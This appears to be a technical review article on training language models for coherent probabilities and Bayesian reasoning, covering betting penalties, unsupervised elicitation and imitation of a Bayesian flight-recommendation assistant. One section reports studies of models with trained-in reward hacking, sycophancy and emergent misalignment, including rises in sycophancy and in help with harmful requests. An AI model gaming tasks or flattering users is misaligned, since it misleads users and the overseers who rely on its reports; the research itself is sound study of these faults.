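| | Facts only | Facts and Brier term | Facts, Brier term and betting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations (median) | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from the two languages (mean) | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The Brier term by itself improved coherence about negations, as expected, since it pushes the probability of a true claim towards 1 and that of its negation towards 0. But only the betting penalty made the Russian and English answers agree on new claims.

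The penalty also improved coherence on a pattern it had not covered. If A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C, and a bettor can profit from a model whose credences violate this rule. The average profit from such bets was 0.0036 before training, 0.020 when models learned only facts, and 0.0015 with both penalties.

Developers could instead correct a model's answers after it gives them, as Paleka and colleagues did with forecasts. Dragonevskiy tried this on the untrained model by replacing its answers with the nearest coherent set. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50% to 47% on claims worded in two ways.

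In all these experiments the training program had a list of related claims, but nobody has such a list for ordinary text. Dragonevskiy therefore replaced the perfect bettor with a small neural network that had to find the profitable bets itself. Half the combinations were decoys, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated one, and could never guarantee a profit. The network learned to put 75% of its money on the genuine combinations, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as in the earlier experiments. However, the model's accuracy on chains of comparisons was only 74%.

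### Larger and different models

The results were weaker for the model with 7 billion parameters. Profits from negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but profits from the two languages fell only from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of the target of halving them. One of the four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. Dragonevskiy then halved the weight of the betting penalty in two new runs and raised the weight of the Brier term from 0.5 to 0.8 in two others. None of the four new runs collapsed, but two runs per setting are too few to establish whether either change prevents collapse.

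A more basic problem is that the 7-billion-parameter model gave nearly every claim a credence near 0 or 1 before training began. Such extreme credences can make it easy to pass tests of negation, even without any knowledge of the subject. Some of the apparent coherence of larger models may therefore come from overconfidence.

The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different company. Average profits from negations fell from 0.221 to 0.076, and accuracy on facts was 82%, compared with 78% for models trained only on facts. When Dragonevskiy replaced "it is not the case that" with "it is false that", a wording not used in the training, the median profit rose from almost zero to 0.005, still far below the 0.126 for models trained only on facts. The result suggests that the model had learned something about negation as well as about the particular words.

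All the claims came from fixed templates, so we don't know how well the method would work on ordinary conversation. Dragonevskiy also acknowledges that betting penalties would not correct a flat-earther whose beliefs are coherent.

### Coherence as a by-product of accuracy

True probabilities are coherent, so a perfect forecaster would also be perfectly coherent. This raises the possibility of training for accuracy alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model with 8 billion adjustable numbers on about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions. The model gave its best guess and a probability, q, that the guess was right. For the news questions, the reward was

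- 1 + 1 − (1 − q)² if the guess was right
- −q² if the guess was wrong

The first 1 rewards accuracy, and the rest is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. Rewarding only accurate probabilities can encourage a model to give useless answers. Without the first 1, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, compared with about 4% when the 1 was included. Suppose the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. If it gives that guess with a probability of 10%, it earns an average of only 0.01 from the Brier part, hardly more than the 0 it would get for "Unknown". Including the 1 raises the average reward for guessing to 0.11.

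Chandak and colleagues then gave the model the ten consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues had written for events up to 2028. They had not explicitly rewarded consistency, but the average violation, measured by guaranteed profit, fell from 0.031 to 0.026, or about 15%. (Their main text gives 44%, which doesn't match their detailed results.) Violations fell most, by 75%, on the check that the probability of "A and B" is consistent with the probabilities of A and B.

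Violations of the negation rule, however, rose by 46%. This can happen even when every forecast improves. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and a model gives 50% to both the event and its opposite. If training moves these forecasts to 80% and 40%, both are closer to the truth, but they now add up to 120%. The model may have had little chance to learn the rule, because most of its training questions asked for a name or a place rather than the probability of an event and its opposite. Paleka and colleagues' repair program improved consistency most on negation, so it might help here.

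### Consistency in place of labels

Rewarding accuracy requires someone to know the right answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do without them. They gave a language model unlabelled examples, such as solutions to maths problems, and searched for the set of "true" and "false" labels that fitted together best. The score for a set of labels was

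α × (the sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − the number of contradictions

The model estimates the probability of each label after seeing all the other examples with their labels. The labels score well if they all seem to follow the same idea, such as mathematical correctness. An example of a contradiction is labelling two solutions to the same problem as correct when they give different answers. The weight α balances the two parts.

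Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It repairs any contradictions, then keeps the change if the score has improved. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, especially early on, so that it doesn't get stuck.

When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the resulting labels, the models were 77% accurate at checking maths solutions and 91% accurate at recognising common misconceptions, compared with 78% and 92% for models fine-tuned on correct labels. They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did as well as one trained with people's labels, scoring higher for chat and safety but lower for maths and code.

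Another test was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people who labelled some of these pairs were right only 60% of the time, while the method was right 80% of the time. The people's labels were perfectly consistent, but only in the sense that they never contradicted themselves, whereas the method looked for labels that followed a pattern the language model had already learned.

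That dependence on what the model has already learned is also the method's main weakness. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only to label the better poem in each pair. It did no better than chance, since mentioning the sun is not part of the usual idea of a good poem. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains more generally that several methods of this kind favour sets of answers that are likely together under the original model. They succeed when the original model's probabilities are a good guide to the task.

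The method can also collapse, much as Dragonevskiy's models did. It can label everything "true", which makes each label easy to predict from the others. When Wen and colleagues removed the check for contradictions, this almost always happened in a task of choosing the more helpful of two answers, but rarely in the task about misconceptions.

The labels can also reflect a property other than the intended one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a related method that needs less computation, along with several that use a model's internal activity to identify what is true. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, the labels from almost every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. In a maths test, they added a character who agreed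 with one of two solutions, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.

Labels that follow political leaning can be perfectly consistent, so a consistency score doesn't reveal this failure. Canavan and colleagues could detect it because they had the correct labels, which the people most likely to need such a method don't have.

### Making a bad habit consistent

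In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained faults into open models, then applied seven kinds of consistency training to see how the faults changed. One kind takes a model's answer to a neutral prompt and trains the model to give the same answer to a version that might lead it to misbehave, for instance because the user suggests a wrong answer. Another trains the model's internal activity to match across the two prompts. These are the average changes in how often the models misbehaved, in percentage points.

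| Fault | Matching the answers | Matching the internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad examples) | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The increase in sycophancy from matching answers could be due to chance, since sycophancy fell in 7 of the 20 runs. But the other five methods, in which models mostly select, score or revise their own answers, also increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

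This is surprising, because Pres and colleagues present sycophancy as a typical inconsistency, and earlier researchers had reduced it with the same two methods. The results differ because the earlier models usually gave good answers to neutral prompts, and training spread those good answers to the tempting prompts. The models that Africa and Mani used were so sycophantic before training that even their answers to neutral prompts were often sycophantic.

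They suggest that reward hacking responded differently because it takes many forms. Some models repeated the same question to raise a count, and others tried to guess the test cases. Sycophantic answers nearly all followed the same pattern of agreement and praise, so consistency training could reinforce a stable habit.

Consistency may not have caused all of the improvements. When Africa and Mani trained models on their own most likely answers, with no selection or comparison, reward hacking fell by 7 percentage points and sycophancy hardly changed. The increase in sycophancy therefore seems to come from selecting or revising answers.

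The faults were artificial, and ordinary assistants may be less vulnerable. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of about 20 percentage points in Llama models that had not yet learned from human feedback, but made almost no difference in versions that had. However, the training also affected behaviour that nobody had targeted. On a test of whether models help with harmful requests, scored up to 1 for the most harmful, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs.

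## Training language models to imitate an ideal Bayesian

A consistency penalty discourages a model from giving conflicting answers, but it doesn't supply the answers an ideal reasoner would give. For a small enough task, researchers can write that reasoner as an ordinary computer program and train a language model to copy its decisions.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a language model sees three flights and recommends one to a simulated user, who then reveals which flight they prefer. Each flight has a departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model isn't told the user's preferences, so it has to infer them from the user's choices.

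Each simulated user gives each of four features a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and 0.5 means a mild preference for expensive ones. The user scores a flight by multiplying each feature's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by its weight and adding up the results. They always choose the flight with the highest score. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one whose weights are all 0.

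The ideal reasoner, which Qiu and colleagues call the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving all 624 the same probability. After each choice it applies Bayes' rule:

P(preferences | choice) = P(choice | preferences) × P(preferences) / P(choice)

Here P(choice | preferences) is 1 if a user with those preferences would have chosen that flight, and 0 if not. P(choice) is the sum of P(choice | preferences) × P(preferences) over all possible preferences, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

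Suppose a user cares either only about leaving early or only about price, with a probability of 0.5 for each. These are two sets of flights from the paper, leaving out duration and stops.

| | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round A | 6:48 pm, $370 | 7:36 am, $100 | 10:00 pm, $550 |
| Round B | 10:00 pm, $280 | 8:24 pm, $910 | 6:00 am, $370 |

In Round A, the user chooses Flight 2. Either kind of user would have chosen it, because it is the earliest and the cheapest. The probability that the user wants to leave early therefore stays at (1 × 0.5)/(1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5. In Round B, the user chooses Flight 3. Only a user who wants to leave early would choose it, so the probability rises to (1 × 0.5)/(1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

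The Bayesian Assistant has to recommend a flight for Round B before seeing that choice. It averages the weights over the possible users, which gives −0.5 for departure time and −0.5 for price, and scores each flight with those averages. Flight 3 scores −0.15, Flight 1 scores −0.6 and Flight 2 scores −0.9, so it recommends Flight 3, which has the highest score. Flight 3 would have been the wrong flight if the user had cared only about price, but it would still have been the best guess.

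### Copying educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning a model on 6,240 such conversations. One trained the model to copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses. The other trained it to recommend the flights the users actually preferred.

Training a model to copy guesses can make sense even when the right answers are available, because the right answer often depends on something the conversation hasn't yet revealed. Before Round B, the early riser and the bargain hunter have had identical conversations. A model trained on their true choices has to learn "Flight 3" for one and "Flight 1" for the other, whereas the Bayesian Assistant recommends Flight 3 to both.

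After five rounds, the researchers tested each model on 100 new sets of flights. The Bayesian Assistant was right 81% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 37% and 58% without special training, and most hardly improved after the first round. People who did the same task for some of the simulated users scored 47%.

This table shows how the training affected Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. All the training was about flights, so the other two columns show how well the skill transferred.

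| | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on true choices | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| For comparison | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) | 84% (Gemma trained on shopping) |

Llama 3 gave similar results. Qwen 2.5 gained less on flights and hotels, and on web shopping the two kinds of training did not produce reliably different results. The shopping test matters most in practice because it used real products with written descriptions, and a shopper's possible preferences are hard to list in full.

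Wrong answers are not useful training data in themselves. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on users' true choices, with 40% replaced by random wrong ones, its accuracy was only 45%. They also gave the Bayesian Assistant bad initial probabilities, which contradicted Gemma's own expectations about users, and Gemma still reached 66% by copying it.

Finally, 500 real people rated how much they cared about each feature and then chose flights in five rounds. Every trained model did worse with them than with the simulated users, partly because people's choices matched their own ratings only 60% of the time. The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations improved from round to round and beat those trained on true choices. They also beat the Bayesian Assistant, which is surprising because they were trained to imitate it.

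### Looking for beliefs inside the models

A model could learn to recommend the right flights without keeping track of what the user wants. In October 2026, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the internals of Qiu and colleagues' models to see whether this had happened, in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The "Bayes-trained" version of Gemma, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, agreed with the Assistant 84% of the time, while the "choice-trained" version, trained on true choices, agreed 69% of the time. When the Bayes-trained model disagreed, it usually favoured the Assistant's second choice over its last.

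The researchers looked for beliefs using probes, which are simple formulas trained to read a particular quantity from a model's internal activity. From about the 15th of Gemma's 42 layers onwards, probes could recover the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities before and after the last choice, and roughly how far a choice had moved them. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the gap between the recovered and true probabilities before the last choice was 0.25 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the choice-trained one. Treating all five weights as equally likely would have given a gap of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature.

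A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried changing the model's beliefs. They took the 500 training conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant was most confident that the user liked, for example, long flights, and averaged the model's internal activity over them. They blended this average into the model's activity during a new conversation and checked whether its recommendation changed when the Bayesian Assistant's would have. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77, and the choice-trained model scored 0.54 in the detailed results (the main text gives 0.52).

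When the researchers swapped the patterns representing beliefs between the two models, the choice-trained model's score rose to 0.61 and the Bayes-trained model's fell from 0.77 to 0.61. This suggests that the Bayes-trained model has better beliefs and also uses them better, since its beliefs alone did not raise the other model's score to 0.77. But one model's patterns may fit badly into another, and the researchers had picked the layers that worked best for the Bayes-trained model.

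The researchers avoided that problem in another test by reading each model's beliefs with probes and feeding them into the Bayesian Assistant's own rule for choosing a flight. This raised the Bayes-trained model's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant by only 2 percentage points, to 86%, so the model was already making nearly full use of its beliefs. It raised the choice-trained model's agreement by 9 points, to 78%, so this model had learned more about the user than its recommendations showed.

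Results were similar for Llama but not for Qwen. Reading out Qwen's beliefs helped both versions of the model about equally, and changing the beliefs inside the Bayes-trained version hardly affected its recommendations. Training a model to copy an ideal agent's choices can therefore improve its decisions without giving it beliefs that drive those decisions.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation between the probabilities a model states and the decisions it makes. Rewarding a model for good decisions improved its decisions without improving its stated probabilities, and rewarding accurate probabilities didn't necessarily improve its decisions. GPT-5.5 and several other newer models made no errors on the simplest problems when allowed to reason. On harder problems, the best models fell short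 mainly because their probabilities were inaccurate.

A larger model doesn't necessarily update well, however. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave open models a series of coin flips and asked them to predict the next one. Smaller models often changed their predictions too little, while larger ones often became far more confident than the flips justified.

### Choosing the questions

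The assistant in the flight task can't choose which flights the user compares. Round A didn't help distinguish the early riser from the bargain hunter, so an assistant that could choose its questions would have started with Round B.

In November 2026, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to copy a Bayesian program that does this. The program asks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is

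uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if you knew the truth

If users never make mistakes, their preferences determine the answer, so the second term is zero. The gain is 0 bits in Round A, where the answer is certain in advance, and 1 bit in Round B, where the answer is equally likely to be Flight 1 or Flight 3.

Li and colleagues tested how well the model could work out hidden logic circuits, recommend a film after ten comparisons, and guess a secret word.

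| | Before training | Trained model | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of circuits solved completely | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| Rank of the recommended film (0 is best, 1 is worst) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Attempts to guess the word | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

In these results, the model wrote down its beliefs before each action, as the program did in the training examples. A version that copied only the actions did almost as well on circuits, but it recommended the user's favourite film 8.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the version that wrote down its beliefs. The action-only model had asked fairly good questions. When the researchers applied an ideal calculation to the answers it had collected, they recovered much of the program's success, so the model mainly lacked the ability to combine the answers.

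The more exact teacher produced the better model on films, but not always on circuits. There, a model that copied only the actions of a program with exact beliefs solved 64% of the sets, while one that copied a program with approximate beliefs solved 92%. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), by two of Qiu's co-authors, interprets the flight results broadly, suggesting that language models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". Another of Li and colleagues' experiments counts against this interpretation. They trained models on two of their three puzzles and tested them on the third, where they did about as badly as the untrained model. The flight, hotel and online shopping tasks all involve inferring someone's tastes from their choices,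 whereas the puzzles have little in common. The models trained on flights may have learned a method for inferring tastes rather than Bayesian reasoning in general.

### A description of people inside the standard

Applying Bayes' rule requires a theory of how hidden facts produce the evidence. To supply such theories, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model write thousands of short programs, such as one describing how athletes' abilities affect who wins a match. They then trained smaller models to reproduce the probabilities each program implied. The trained models' answers also moved closer to people's. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the programs more than an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama did, but the programs could as easily be wrong as Gemini.

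In the flight task, the evidence is what people choose, so interpreting it requires a theory of how people choose. Qiu and colleagues wanted a standard for the assistant and were not trying to reproduce human behaviour, but their Bayesian Assistant assumes that users have fixed preferences and always choose the flight that suits them best. Its recommendations are ideal only for users who fit these assumptions, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not.

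Suppose the early riser clicks on Flight 1 by mistake in Round B. The Bayesian Assistant then gives the user's true preferences a probability of 0. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no later choice can raise it above 0. If users choose a worse flight 10% of the time, 41% of them will do so at least once in five rounds.

An assistant could instead allow for a 10% chance of a slip, split equally between the two worse flights. After the mistaken click, it would put the probability that the user is an early riser at (0.05 × 0.5)/(0.05 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 5%. One more correct choice like the one in Round B would bring this back to 50%, and another would raise it to 95%.

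Qiu and colleagues tested simulated users who sometimes chose a worse flight. When users did this 10% to 60% of the time, the Bayes-trained Gemma was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant. Gemma had probably copied the all-or-nothing rule only approximately, and so never ruled anything out completely. The researchers concluded that language models are more robust to such noise than symbolic programs. But they compared Gemma only with a program that assumed there was no noise. The forgiving assistant is also a symbolic program, and it might well have been more accurate than Gemma.

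Closer agreement with the ideal does not always mean better recommendations. Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced some of the users' earlier choices with random ones. The Bayesian Assistant recommended the flight the user really wanted 81% of the time with no random choices, 68% with one and 42% with three, which is not far above chance. In the conversations with three random choices, a model that ignored them would have served the user better but agreed less with the Bayesian Assistant.

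Li and colleagues' program makes the opposite mistake. It models film preferences with a noisy-choice formula, which assumes that people sometimes make mistakes, although the simulated users in the test never do. The program therefore treats repeated questions as informative and repeats a question on 6% of turns. This wastes the question but doesn't rule out the user's true preferences, so the error did less harm here than wrongly assuming that people never make mistakes.

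Using equal starting probabilities also assumes that as many people want expensive flights as cheap ones. Untrained Gemma's predictions don't seem to have reflected this assumption, since it scored only 37% across all 624 simulated users but around 60% on those whose preferences matched what real people had reported.

The assumption of fixed preferences is harder to notice. Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the order of the earlier rounds and saw it as a strength of the models that this made no difference. Ignoring the order is right if the user's tastes never change. But someone who chose cheap flights twice and then early flights twice may have started travelling for work, and an assistant that ignored the order would miss that change.

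Qiu and colleagues attribute the mismatch between people's ratings and choices to people being inconsistent. They had asked participants to follow their own ratings, so some mismatches were probably slips. Others may come from the formula, in which the value of a flight can only rise or only fall as departure gets later. A person who prefers to leave around noon can't express that with any weight, so choosing a noon flight would look like a mistake.

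An assistant that allowed for slips would still be unable to tell which choices were slips. If a user who has always bought the cheapest ticket suddenly paid $910, the assistant would mostly disregard that choice. This would help if the user had clicked on the wrong flight, but not if they had changed their mind.
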